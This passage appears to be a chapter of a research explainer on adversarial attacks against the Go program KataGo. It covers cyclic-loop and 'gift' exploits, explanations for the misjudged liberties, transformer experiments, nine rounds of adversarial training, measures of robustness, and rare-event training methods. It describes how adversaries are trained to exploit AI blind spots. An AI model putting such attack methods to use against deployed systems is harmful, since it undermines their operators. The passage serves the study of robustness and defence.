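David Wu has suggested what the faulty rule might be. The KataGo networks in these experiments are convolutional, so each layer updates every point on the board using only that point and its immediate neighbours. Information about a distant stone has to travel through many layers, one point at a time. KataGo also has some layers that summarise the whole board, but a summary doesn't show which liberties belong to which string.

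Wu thinks that the network counts a string's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. Each stone adds its own liberties to the totals it has received and passes the sum on. The message from stone i to a neighbouring stone j is

m(i→j) = (liberties of i) + Σₖ m(k→i)

where k runs over all of i's connected neighbours except j. A stone's estimate for the whole string is its own liberties plus all the messages it receives. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each liberty touches only one stone of the string.

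In one branching string, stone B touches A, C and D. A has one liberty, B has none, C has two and D has one, so the string has four. B receives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which is correct. B sends A its own count plus those from C and D, 0 + 2 + 1 = 3, and A adds its own liberty to get 4. Further steps change nothing, because every path ends at the tip of a branch.

In a loop of 16 stones around a 3-by-3 area, with three liberties in all, each stone has received reports about all the others from both directions after 15 steps. A stone with no liberties of its own receives 3 from each side, so its estimate is 6. The messages keep circulating, and after 31 steps its estimate is 12. If an enemy stone replaces one of the loop's stones that has no liberties, the rest form a chain with two ends, and the estimate stays at 3 however many steps follow.

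A group with 3 liberties may be close to capture, while one with 12 is usually in little danger. To avoid counting the same liberties more than once around a loop, the messages would have to record where each liberty came from or which part of the loop they had already covered. Small loops, such as the ring around a one-point eye, are very common and don't need this record because a few layers are enough to take in the whole shape.

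The example is simplified, and two facts complicate the hypothesis. KataGo's network receives liberty counts as input, so it shouldn't have to work out the current count of a solidly connected string. It also misjudges some loops that have a stone missing. Both would make sense if the network uses message passing to judge larger groups, whose stones are not all connected yet, and to predict who will win a race to capture. Wu acknowledged that the details might be wrong, but he was more than 70% confident that the main cause was a combination of convolutional networks and scarce data.

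### What happens when the loop is broken?

Wu tested the role of the loop by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. In some versions he broke the loop but kept the group inside it surrounded, which is possible because stones that touch only diagonally can block an escape without forming a connected string. KataGo misjudged the positions with complete loops but had no trouble with the positions with broken loops. It made no difference whether most of the looping group's liberties were outside the loop or shared with the group inside. When Wu tried similar positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another reproduction of AlphaZero, all three made large errors.

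Wang and colleagues made even smaller edits. In a position from a real game, they changed the colour of one stone to break the loop. The edit changed the score by at most one point and did not affect the best moves, the liberty counts or the safety of any group. Many KataGo networks nevertheless evaluated the two boards very differently. A general weakness at reading complicated fights would not explain this, because the two fights are practically the same.

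To find the source of the difference inside the network, they then compared activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, for each pair of positions. Each layer of this network has 256 channels, each holding one number for every point on the board. At layer 26, breaking the loop changed two or three channels across the entire board. Earlier layers showed no comparable change.

The same channels stood out when Wang and colleagues compared the original network with a later one trained on cyclic positions. These channels also differed, though less, when the group in the loop was safe anyway. As a control, the researchers changed a stone in a position where the loop was already broken, and the channels showed nothing unusual. They therefore seem to respond to the loop itself.

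The error may still begin before layer 26. The network trained on cyclic positions gradually diverges from the original after about layer 11, and the difference becomes pronounced around layer 16 and especially around layers 21 and 22. The comparison also covers only a few positions and does not show what the channels compute. A direct test of Wu's hypothesis would check whether some activations track the liberty count and are too high on loops.

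### A Go program without convolution

If convolution causes the problem, a network that can connect distant points directly should avoid it. Tseng and colleagues tested this by replacing the layers between KataGo's inputs and outputs with a vision transformer, a type of network originally designed for images. They kept the inputs, the outputs and most of the training method. The transformer divides the board into 2-by-2 patches, and in every layer each patch can draw information from any other.

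Tseng and colleagues started with a 4-layer network, then used 8 and then 16 layers. Each larger network first trained on games by its smaller predecessors and then continued with self-play. The number of visits per full search rose from 600 to 2,000. All the data came from the transformers' own games, so the program couldn't inherit the weakness from a convolutional program's games. Training took 1,247 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor). They estimate that a more efficient number format would have reduced this to 563.

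The transformer's estimated Elo rating is 3,863 at 32,768 visits per move, just below the highest rating any human had reached, and 3,974 at 65,536 visits. It reached ninth place on the KGS server and won two of three games against professionals. *Vision transformer*, the researchers' online collection of these games, shows that the loss began with the Flying Dagger opening. KataGo had needed hand-picked training positions to play this opening well, and the transformer trained without them. A second known weakness therefore reappeared in a different kind of network.

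The original cyclic adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Kellin Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits without computer help, and found this attack the easiest of the newer ones to carry out.

The extra training for the attack took an estimated 409 GPU-days, nearly three quarters of the estimate for training the transformer it defeated. Including the original adversary's training, the total was more than four times the transformer's. The result shows that the transformer has the weakness, but not that an attacker starting from scratch could exploit it with little compute.

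As a control, Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network by the same method. It lost heavily to the adversary that had trained against the transformer, which suggests that the two kinds of network share a weakness. The weakness appeared early in training in both and showed no sign of fading. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so transformers may be slightly more robust at a given strength.

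The adversary beat the transformer even on boards as small as 13 by 13, which suggests that the problem is not just that sixteen layers are too few to analyse a large loop. On an 11-by-11 board, Tseng and colleagues built a position with a loop that Black was winning. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When they changed one stone to break the loop, it correctly gave White 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, its estimate for the unbroken loop was also correct, giving White 6.5%. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would learn to handle loops.

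The experiment shows that a network can have this weakness without convolution. Wu could still be right about how convolutional networks count liberties, since a transformer may learn a different shortcut that also fails on loops. A transformer's layers can combine information from distant points, but training rewards a more general method only if the simple one fails often enough. Before the experiment, Wu said he didn't know whether a transformer would do better.

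On 29 July 2026, KataGo's project page announced the first release to support transformers and described the new models as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. The main training run began switching its self-play to transformers on 25 August. The announcements include no results on cyclic groups. Even if the new networks handle them well, the architecture may not be the reason, because the run has included games seeded with cyclic positions since December 2022.

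### Learning from human games

Self-play may not be necessary for the weakness either. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two Go networks on a million games between strong human players. One had ten convolutional blocks, and the other had seven convolutional and three transformer blocks.

The cyclic adversary played the convolutional network and the mixed network 30 times each from 24 positions. These positions came from its games against KataGo, and each already contained a loop. The convolutional network lost 70% of its 720 games and the mixed network lost 24%. The adversary was not trained further against either network, so the 24% may understate the mixed network's vulnerability. Further training greatly raised the adversary's win rate against Tseng and colleagues' transformer.

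Ju and colleagues also had the networks predict who would own the stones at the end of the game, from −1 for White to +1 for Black. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. A confident prediction for the wrong player has a squared error of 4, and a prediction of 0, which favours neither player, has an error of 1. If these averages cover the stones in the loop, the convolutional network usually assigned them to the wrong player. The mixed network did much better, but its error was still slightly larger than if it had always predicted 0.

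The architecture therefore seems to affect how severe the weakness is. A convolutional network can also apparently misjudge loops without any self-play training. Human games contain few loops too, so training on them does little to teach a network a rule that handles loops. The evidence is limited because both networks were small and far weaker than full-strength KataGo, so some of their losses may reflect weak play in general.

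### Ladders are common but still hard

Lack of practice doesn't explain every persistent error. Errors with ladders, the long chases across the board described earlier, persist even though ladders are common. Ju and colleagues collected 1,655,000 examples of ladders from their million human games. If large, endangered loops arise in less than 0.1% of games, fewer than 1,000 of those games would contain one.

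Ladders are hard because the result can depend on a single stone on the far side of the board. Each move in the chase is nearly forced, so a person can follow the sequence diagonally until it reaches that stone or the edge. A network without search has to judge the result directly. Ju and colleagues cite Tian and colleagues' 2019 ELF OpenGo paper as evidence that programs modelled on AlphaZero struggle with ladders.

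To measure what their own networks had learned, they froze each one and trained a small additional output to predict whether the fleeing stones would escape. The stones escaped in half of the examples. On new ladders, the predictions were right 59% of the time for the convolutional network and 80% for the mixed one. Predictions too close to zero counted as wrong, so a network with many such predictions could score below 50%.

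Both networks trained on the same games, so the difference comes from the architecture, not from how many ladders they had seen. Self-play also corrects mistakes about ladders more readily than mistakes about loops. A player who misreads a ladder often loses stones within a few dozen moves, and the opponent only has to continue an obvious chase. Such losses provide many training examples that correct the mistake, which may be why AlphaGo Zero eventually learned ladders even though it started late. An endangered loop seldom arises, and when it does, the opponent usually misjudges it too.

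### The gift attack

The gift attack involves no loop, so miscounted liberties on a loop cannot explain it. KataGo adds a stone to another of its own where the adversary can capture both with a single stone, and the adversary does so. KataGo would then need to take that stone back, but this would return the whole board to its position before KataGo added its stone. The version of the superko rule in these games forbids this. The adversary has arranged for one of its dead groups to depend on the exchange, so that group comes back to life.

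KataGo trained with superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks moves the rule forbids. This input probably comes too late to help, because the recapture is not yet possible when KataGo offers the two stones. The network has to predict that the recapture will be illegal two moves later. Superko seldom decides a game, so a network that fails to predict when it will apply would make few mistakes in ordinary self-play.

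That can only be part of the explanation. Tseng and colleagues point out that the gift would not benefit KataGo even if the recapture were legal. The network must therefore also overrate the exchange itself, for reasons nobody has identified.

The weakness existed before the adversary found it. The attack worked mainly against the version of KataGo it had trained against, but Wu found that older networks misjudged the same positions. Those networks may not have played into the positions. A misjudgement can therefore persist across many versions of a program even if an attack works against only one.

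Pelrine reproduced the gift attack against KataGo when it played without search, but could not when it used 256 or 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suggest that search defeats the attack because KataGo must rate the exchange highly enough to play it, and searching a little further there reveals the disaster. The damage always follows within a small, fixed number of moves. In a cyclic attack, the attacker can delay the capture much longer, so the same amount of search may not reach it.

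### Which explanation fits best?

Tseng and colleagues conclude that either AlphaZero-style training or deep learning more generally causes the cyclic weakness. They consider self-play a likely cause, but the results with human games partly support the broader explanation. The table compares each explanation's predictions about loops with the results of the two experiments.

| Explanation | Transformer trained by self-play | Convolutional network trained on human games |
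|---|---|---|
| Convolution is the cause | Should judge loops well | Should misjudge loops |
| Self-play is the cause | Should misjudge loops | Should judge loops better |
| Networks learn simple rules that fit common cases | Should misjudge loops | Should misjudge loops |
| Result | Lost 78% of games to a retrained adversary | Lost 70% of games that started with a loop |

Only the third explanation predicts both results, but the other two still matter. The mixed network's better results suggest that some architectures make a general rule easier to learn. Self-play matters because it determines which positions the network sees. Human games contain too few loops because people seldom play into them. A self-play agent could in principle generate as many as it needs, but its own judgement doesn't lead it to. The human-game experiment can't show whether a stronger convolutional network would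 have the same weakness if it learned from opponents who exploit loops.

The explanations also imply different remedies. If the architecture were the whole problem, a better network would learn to handle loops from the same games. If self-play were the problem, different opponents should expose the error. If networks generally learn simple rules, new examples will help, but perhaps only in similar positions.

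People need far fewer examples. Wu has remarked that they grasp the cyclic shape from just a few, and according to Tseng and colleagues, amateurs can defend against the cyclic attacks almost every time. They only need to capture the small group inside the loop before the opponent captures the loop, which is easy because the inside group has few liberties and cannot be saved. The attacks differ in the size of the loop and the shape of the group inside, but a person who can beat one version can almost certainly beat the others.

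The comparison with human players is not entirely fair, because people know what a loop is before they learn Go, and someone can explain the danger to them in a sentence. They can also trace the stones with a finger and notice when they return to the start. KataGo has to learn from the results of its games that loops matter, and in ordinary self-play those results almost never depend on loops.

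## What happens when the missing positions are added to training?

If KataGo misjudges loops because its games contain too few of them, the simplest remedy is to start some self-play games from positions that already contain a loop. In 2019, three years before the cyclic attack became known, Wu had tried the same idea on a single Go problem that no program could handle.

### Igo Hatsuyoron 120

The problem is number 120 in Igo Hatsuyoron, the eighteenth-century collection mentioned earlier. The position contains a huge string with only one liberty left, and races between large groups in which a single liberty can decide the result. People have published whole books about the problem without settling who wins. Wu described the experiment in 2019 on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street.

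Wu took a KataGo network about as strong as ELF OpenGo and trained it for one more week on 28 GPUs. About 70% of the self-play games started from positions in the problem. The other 30% were ordinary games, which helped the network keep its general skill. One in six of the games from the problem began at its original position. The rest began at later positions, taken from human analyses or from lines that KataGo had favoured early in the week. KataGo received no information about which moves humans thought best.

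Wu also adjusted White's extra points so that the network rated each starting position as roughly even. A one-point mistake could then decide the game. The outcome was also uncertain, so each result provided close to one bit of information, far more than a typical result inside a blind spot.

KataGo kept changing its preferred line during the week, often to variations that humans already knew. One of the strangest moves in the accepted solution, the "guzumi", reappeared only in the last few days. By the end, KataGo could tell apart positions that differed by a single liberty in the main fights, and it suggested several new moves. Black wins by three points in the best human line, but White wins by one or two in KataGo's.

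The network had therefore learned something from a week of suitable games that it had not learned from 4.2 million ordinary ones. But this was a single run with no control. Besides seeding the games, Wu had halved the replay window and given extra weight to positions where the policy network was far from the search result. Some seeded games may also have started after the guzumi had been played, which would have made the move easier to find. Wu didn't know whether the program would have got stuck if every seeded game had started from the original position.

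Nobody could measure the final network's accuracy either, because the true solution is unknown. In some lines its estimates were badly wrong, and in others it needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on what seemed to be the right move. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, a volunteer later trained a stronger network on the problem for close to a year. The host of the Go Magic interview said that by February 2022 the main line was 205 moves long and ended with White one point ahead.

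Such concentrated training can also damage other skills. Wu trained another network for months on only 9-by-9 boards, including many positions that KataGo had misjudged. The KataGo project warns users that this network will have lost the ability to evaluate other board sizes. A program meant for ordinary games can therefore devote only part of its training to any one weakness.

### Adding loops to KataGo's training

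In mid-December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. Wu wrote the first positions by hand, based on the adversary's games. He added more as online players found other kinds of loops, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. These were a small fraction of the games that KataGo started from unusual positions of all kinds, which made up about 14% of its games in 2023, according to Tseng and colleagues.

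Seeding makes both conditions for a corrective game more likely. The misjudged position no longer has to arise by chance, and the refutation is easier to find because much of the trap is already in place. In the earlier example, only 8 games in 10 billion were corrective. If 0.08% of games start from such a position and the attacker finds the capture in half of those games, 4 games in 10,000 are corrective, which is 500,000 times the earlier rate.

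The total number of seeded games was still modest. KataGo recorded about 266 million positions between the start of this training and its May 2023 network. At about 48 positions per game, that is about 5.5 million games, and about 4,400 of them would have been seeded if the share stayed at 0.08%.

Adding the missing positions to training was enough to stop the original adversary, which had previously won every game when KataGo played without search. *Early adversarial training*, a page of results and game records from the team that built the adversary, reports that KataGo's May 2023 network beat it in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) even without search. With 32 visits per move, the network won all 50 test games.

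Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary against the newer networks for a further 1,155 GPU-days, about half as much compute as the original training. The adversary began winning again, taking 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. It still captured a loop, but now built it along the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on two later networks. Since the start of the seeding, the December 2023 network had trained on 3.3 times as much data as the May 2023 network, and the May 2024 network on 4.7 times as much. The table shows how the retrained adversaries performed, each using 600 visits per move.

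| KataGo network | Extra training for the adversary | Adversary's wins at 4,096 KataGo visits | Adversary's wins with more KataGo search |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 1,155 GPU-days | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 1,098 GPU-days | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 293 GPU-days | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

The adversaries in the last two rows both started from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network, so their extra training is in addition to the training in the first row.

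The rising win rates do not mean that KataGo was becoming more vulnerable, because each row pairs a different network with a different adversary. Against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, the last adversary won 35% of games, while its predecessor won 27%. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the earlier adversary had settled on a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve. It built nearly the same shape inside the loop every time.

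After Tseng and colleagues reported the December 2023 results, KataGo's developers added positions from the new attacks to the training data in February 2024. By May, the adversary that had won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits won only 3%. The gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits. But 293 GPU-days of training produced the adversary in the last row, which builds a larger, elongated loop. This training used about 0.7% as much computation as training the May 2024 network, or 9% including the adversary's earlier training.

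The defence did make some attacks harder for people. *Positional adversarial training*, the team's page on the December 2023 and May 2024 networks, describes how Pelrine copied the attacks by hand. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits using the attack with the fixed inner shape, and had to combine the final threat to the loop with a threat to capture other stones. The attack with the larger loop was easier and worked on the third attempt, against the same network at 4,096 visits.

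### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers added new positions only after someone had found a new attack. Tseng and colleagues tested whether a program could become robust if attack and defence alternated many times. They started from the 2022 KataGo network that had lost to the original adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained the network to resist the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved network.

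During each defence, 18% of the victim's games were against a frozen copy of the adversary, 225 times the 0.08% share that KataGo had started with. The rest were ordinary self-play. The adversary played the attacking moves itself, so the victim didn't depend on its own copy to find the refutation. This method needs more games than seeding with well-chosen positions, but it doesn't require anyone to understand the attack.

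Playing 18% of games against the adversary was a compromise. These games supplied about 10% of the training data, because the victim trained only on its own moves in them. In preliminary tests, the victim often became much weaker at ordinary Go when such games supplied 20% or more of the data, and it learned the defence more slowly when they supplied 5% or less. After nine rounds, the final victim was about 107 Elo points weaker than the original network at 4,096 visits, but still far above human level.

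With each defence, the victim playing at 256 visits soon won more than 95% of games against the latest adversary, and it usually beat all the earlier ones too. But it rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries play weak Go apart from their trap.

The nine defences took 282 GPU-days, just over 1% of the computation used to train the original network. The nine attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times as much as the defences. The ratio is about 15 without the last adversary, which served only to test the final victim. Most of the computation used to add another variant therefore went into finding it.

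Tseng and colleagues then tested the final victim against three adversaries. One was the ninth in the series, and the other two had never played any of the victims from earlier rounds. The first of these two was trained from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, and the second from the finished version. The table gives the total computation used to train each adversary, including computation for the earlier attacks, as a share of the computation used to train the victim.

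| Adversary | Training compared with the victim's | Wins with less victim search | Wins with more victim search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth in the series | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| New, from the early version | just under 5% | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 visits |
| New, from the finished version | 9% | 91% at 512 visits | 5% at 4,096 visits |

All three used cyclic attacks. The first new adversary leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture and leads the victim to build a long loop with gaps in it. It then threatens to cut the loop at one of these gaps. The victim fills the gap, but this removes its own last spare liberty, so it loses the whole loop. The victim could have saved the loop by capturing some of the exposed stones.

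The defence had some effect. The new adversaries rarely won once the victim used 4,096 visits, while the original adversary had won 97% of its games against the original network with that much search. But the ninth adversary still won 42% of games when the victim used 16 times as many visits.

### Why a fixed adversary overstates the repair

The new adversary showed that a substantial cyclic weakness remained after the February 2024 update, even though a test against the existing adversaries would have suggested that it was almost gone. Resistance to existing adversaries therefore doesn't show that a system will resist new ones.

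Results against any one adversary give only a lower bound on exploitability, which depends on the best possible opponent. If the network has trained on that adversary's attack, testing against it amounts to testing on the training data. The bound is then especially weak, because training has made this one opponent less successful without necessarily affecting the best one.

Against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits, the older adversary won 3% of games, for an average result of 2 × 0.03 − 1 = −0.94 on the scale from −1 to +1. Exploitability can never be below 0, so this result gives no information about it. The new adversary won 75%, for an average of +0.5, so the network's exploitability was at least 0.5 if that adversary played both colours equally often.

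An adaptive test, which trains a new adversary against the repaired network, is therefore more informative. But it can also overstate the repair, because the adversary's training may fail. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their victims when the victims used 16 or more visits, but the ninth adversary later beat all of those victims, even at high visits.

Failures of this kind are hard to predict. The original adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against a victim that used search. A flat training curve may therefore mean that no better attack exists, or only that the adversary hasn't found one yet.

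### Three definitions of robustness

Exploitability can also miss an important weakness. The ninth adversary won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits, for an average result of −0.16. That average is no evidence of exploitability, even though the victim lost those games to a trap that an amateur could avoid. Tseng and colleagues therefore use three other definitions of robustness.

In the test for human robustness, a hypothetical observer who knows everything chooses when to hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program is human-robust if there is no point at which that person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a substantially better result. The observer chooses the moment because nobody could expect an amateur to outplay KataGo throughout a game. None of the defended programs passed, since an amateur who took over in time could have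 stopped the attacks.

Training-compute robustness at level p is the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins at least a share 1 − p of games against the victim, while using no more computation per move than the victim does. Dividing this by the computation used to train the victim gives a relative figure. At the 50% level, that figure can't exceed 1, because an attacker could always use the same amount of computation to train a copy of the victim, which would win half the games.

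Experiments can only establish upper limits, since an attack that needs less training may exist. For the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits, the limit at the 50% level is about 9%, because an adversary with that much training won 56% of games. For the final victim of the nine rounds, the limit is 26% at 4,096 visits and 5% at 512 visits.

Inference-compute robustness measures how quickly a program overcomes an attack as it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly the program improves against a copy of itself whose search is fixed. The program lacks this robustness if it needs much more extra search to beat the adversary than to beat its copy. All the defended programs lacked it against their strongest adversaries, though they did well against some others, including the first new adversary in the table above.

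### Too many variants, or too little training?

Wu thinks cyclic positions come in too many forms for examples to cover. In the Go Magic interview, he explains that even ordinary races to capture depend on how many liberties each group has, whether the groups share them, how large the eyes are, whether there is a ko (a point where the players can keep recapturing) and how many groups are involved. These factors can combine, and a loop adds more complications.

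Suppose, as a rough illustration, that eight features matter and each has three possible settings, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. The 4,400 seeded games before May 2023 would not supply even one example of each. If 0.3% of games had been seeded from the start until May 2024, there would have been about 78,000 seeded games, or 12 per combination. A network that generalised well would not need an example of every combination, but KataGo apparently generalises poorly between them.

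The nine rounds support this explanation. The adversaries changed the size of the loop, its place on the board and the group inside it. One round used a very large inner group, others used small ones or added kos, and the last used a small diamond. The victims kept losing to new versions after learning to beat the old ones.

The gaps also seem to exist before anyone exploits them. The adversary trained against the May 2024 network also beat older networks, so the weakness it exploited existed before the February 2024 update. The ninth adversary won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never played. That network had trained on hand-picked positions, while the victims in the nine rounds had trained against adversaries, and both still had some of the same weaknesses.

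The other explanation is that the defences were too small. KataGo devoted less than 1% of its games to loops, whereas Wu devoted 70% to teaching a network one difficult problem. Wang and colleagues found that retraining their adversary took more computation for each gain in win rate than attacking the undefended network had. They consider it plausible that, with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo would require too much computation. Tseng and colleagues likewise suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully, because defending against any single attack takes so little computation.

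The compute used by successive attacks gives this some support. The first-round adversary took 238 GPU-days to reach a victim with 1,024 visits, while the ninth took 1,005 GPU-days to reach one with 512. The adversaries in between often stalled at 64 visits or fewer. The comparison is imprecise because the researchers changed the settings along the way and stopped some runs early. Of the attacks on KataGo itself, the last used the least compute.

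Playing a larger share of training games against adversaries is probably not enough on its own. The victims in the nine rounds played 18% of their games against adversaries and still lost to new ones. But in each round they faced a single adversary that repeated much the same trap, so they saw many examples of only a few variants. Training on a wider variety of loops therefore makes sense under both explanations. The explanations differ on whether a feasible amount of training could exhaust the effective variants, and nine rounds are too few to tell.

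If finding attacks still takes the most resources, more efficient ways of finding them would help most. Choosing the starting positions automatically would also reduce the need for hand-written examples. Tseng and colleagues suggest continuing to update the program while an attacker is learning to beat it. In their experiments, most adversaries could train against the same frozen network for as long as necessary.

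### The cyclic weakness in 2026

In the Go Magic interview, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the "vast majority" of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the problem unsolved, because there are "too many corner cases" and nobody knows how to make a network reliable in all of them. Certain combinations of a large loop and other unusual features can still cause mistakes.

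The published tests fit this assessment, but they are getting old. The most recent published attempt to train a new adversary against KataGo appears to be the one against the May 2024 network. That same month, KataGo's developers began releasing stronger networks with a larger design, which Tseng and colleagues did not test because they would have had to change their software.

KataGo continued to train on blind spots and other misjudged positions through 2025, according to its page of extra networks. After the project introduced transformer networks in summer 2026, the Go analysis service AI Sensei switched to the strongest of them. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports "fewer misreads in complicated fights" with the same amount of search, but gives no figures and does not mention loops.

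KataGo in 2026 may therefore be considerably harder to exploit than the May 2024 network was. Testing this would require training a new adversary against it, because good results on the old positions would show only that KataGo has learned those positions.

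## Can rare failures be given more weight?

KataGo's developers could add loops to its training only because people and adversaries had already found the weakness. A method that picked out failures automatically would not depend on such discoveries. It could give more weight to the few informative examples training already produces, or change the simulation so that failures happen more often.

### Repeating surprising positions

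Since January 2020, KataGo has given extra weight to positions where its search disagrees with its policy network. KataGo's documentation calls this policy surprise weighting. It measures the disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σₐ π(a) ln [π(a) / P(a)]

where P(a) is a move's prior and π(a) is its probability in the search's training target. D is zero if the two agree, and large if the search favours a move that the policy network had nearly ruled out.

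KataGo would normally write each fully searched position into the training data once. This weighting redistributes the same total weight within each game, giving every position 0.5 and dividing the other half of the total among positions in proportion to D. KataGo then writes each position as many times as the whole-number part of its weight, and once more with a probability equal to the fractional part.

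Suppose a game has 100 fully searched positions, and one of them accounts for 40% of the divergence. Its weight is

0.5 + 0.4 × 50 = 20.5

so KataGo writes it 20 or 21 times. The other 99 positions have an average weight of 0.8. The documentation describes the method as one of the larger improvements in KataGo's 2020 training run.

The extra weight can be large when the search corrects a badly underrated move. If a move has a prior of 0.008% and the search gives it 60% of the visits, D is about 5, assuming the other moves keep their relative probabilities. If the prior was already 50%, D is only about 0.02. But KataGo calculates D after adding noise to the priors. If noise raises the first move's prior to 2.5%, D falls to about 1.6, so the same noise that helped the search find the move also reduces the position's extra weight. According to the documentation, using the noised priors was an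 arbitrary choice, and using the original priors might work very slightly better.

Surprise weighting can only give more weight to what the search has found. If the search misses the refutation, the policy target stays close to the priors and D is near zero. The position's weight then falls towards 0.5, so KataGo learns less from it than it would without the method. In the earlier example of a three-move capture, 56 million games would probably contain no capture, so the method would have nothing to repeat.

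The copies also add no new information about the result, because all 20 come from one game. If a late blunder decided that game, the value network trains on the same misleading result 20 times. A loss after the network confidently predicted a win would be a more direct sign of a blind spot than a surprising move. KataGo gives positions with surprising values a little extra weight, but its documentation calls this "much more experimental and unproven".

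### Importance sampling

KataGo changes how often each position appears in the training data and does not correct for this. According to its documentation, this does little harm to the policy network, which only has to suggest moves for the search to examine. That reasoning does not apply to a value estimate, which should reflect how often each result actually occurs.

Importance sampling makes rare events more frequent and weights each example to compensate. If an event has true probability p and the simulator produces it with probability q, each occurrence gets weight p/q. For example, if a failure occurs on one day in 10,000 and the simulator produces it on half of all days, each failure gets a weight of 0.0002 and each normal day a weight of almost 2. The weighted average has the same expected value as an ordinary average, so it is unbiased.

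Simulating failures more often and reweighting the results can greatly reduce the variance of the estimate. Suppose failures occur on about one day in 10,000, each costs the same, and normal days cost nothing. Estimating the average daily cost to within about 10% then takes roughly a million days at the real failure rate, but only about 100 if half the simulated days contain a failure. If normal days account for most of the cost, however, simulating fewer of them makes the estimate less precise.

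Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, developed an algorithm that adjusts the sampling rate as it learns. At each state s, it estimates how much of the value comes from rare events, T(s), and how much from everything else, U(s). It then produces a rare event with probability

|T(s)| / (|T(s)| + |U(s)|)

while keeping this probability slightly above 0 and below 1.

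Frank and colleagues first tried their algorithm on small artificial problems where a rare event occurred on one step in 1,000 and brought a reward of about 10,000, compared with about 1 for a normal step. For these problems, the formula implies a sampling rate of roughly 27%. For every step their algorithm took, they gave ordinary learning 2,300 steps, enough for a 90% chance of seeing at least one rare event, but its estimates were still less accurate.

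They also simulated a telecommunications network connecting ten North American cities. Each link failed about once every four years, and a failure could cut off part of the network and incur large penalties. The algorithm made links fail about every 54 days instead. Its estimate of the network's value converged quickly, while the estimate from ordinary learning fluctuated widely and took much longer to reach the same value.

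Frank and colleagues assume that the true probability of the event is known, that the simulator can change it, and that the agent's actions don't affect it. A link failure can meet these conditions, but a capture in Go does not, because it depends on what both players do. Their experiments only evaluated fixed behaviour. *FIRE* (2022) later used the same weights in Q-learning, which also learns which actions to take. It did this to manage failures in edge computing, which runs services close to their users.

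Importance sampling becomes less reliable when a failure takes many decisions, because the weights multiply. A cyclic attack can take more than 100 moves to build. Suppose each of 100 decisions multiplies the weight by an independent random factor with an average of 1 and an average square of 1.1. The average squared weight is then 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, so a few examples can dominate the estimate. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier methods that adapt the sampling automatically do not scale well to long sequences of decisions. The paper's methods, which make the sampling depend on the current state, were more accurate than several alternatives on a control task.

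Even perfect importance sampling would not correct the value of the endangered group in the earlier example. Copies of the agent lose with Black only 8 times in a million, so a more precise estimate of their results would still rate the position as won. Importance sampling also keeps rare positions at their original share of the average loss, so the network gains little by learning a more complicated rule for them. Seeding games with loops, by contrast, deliberately changes that share.

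### Dense reinforcement learning

The curse of rarity, the problem that Liu and Feng describe in self-driving cars, combines rare dangers with a huge number of possible traffic situations. As a car improves, its failures become rarer and each further improvement becomes harder to learn. They define the rarity of an event that makes up a fraction ρ of the data as

r = −log₁₀ ρ

so one event in 10,000 has a rarity of 4. In the variance calculation from the earlier discussion of rare losses, the factor 1/ρ is then 10^r. They describe this as exponential growth, but r is a logarithm, so the variance is simply inversely proportional to the probability.

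One response is to train only on the events that matter. Liu and Feng explain in an earlier version of the argument that crashes alone are not enough, because a car also has to learn from near misses which actions avoid a crash. Much of the drive before a crash may also be irrelevant, so a useful method has to pick out individual moments rather than whole drives.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) gave rare failures more weight when training the traffic around a self-driving car. The surrounding vehicles learned which manoeuvres would expose the car's failures. The car itself did not learn, so the experiment concerns finding failures, not correcting them.

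The method removes uncritical moments, which are those where no available action changes the expected result. It then connects the critical moments on either side, so a crash affects learning at the moments that could have caused or prevented it. If the method identifies uncritical moments correctly, removing them reduces the variance of the gradient without changing its expected value.

In practice, nobody can calculate the exact effect of every action, so Feng and colleagues used a model that estimates the risk of a crash within a short time, such as one second. In one test, a neural network controlled the eight vehicles closest to the car and received a reward only if the car crashed. The method discarded 99.3% of time steps. The network learned to cause crashes, while an otherwise identical network that trained on every step made no progress.

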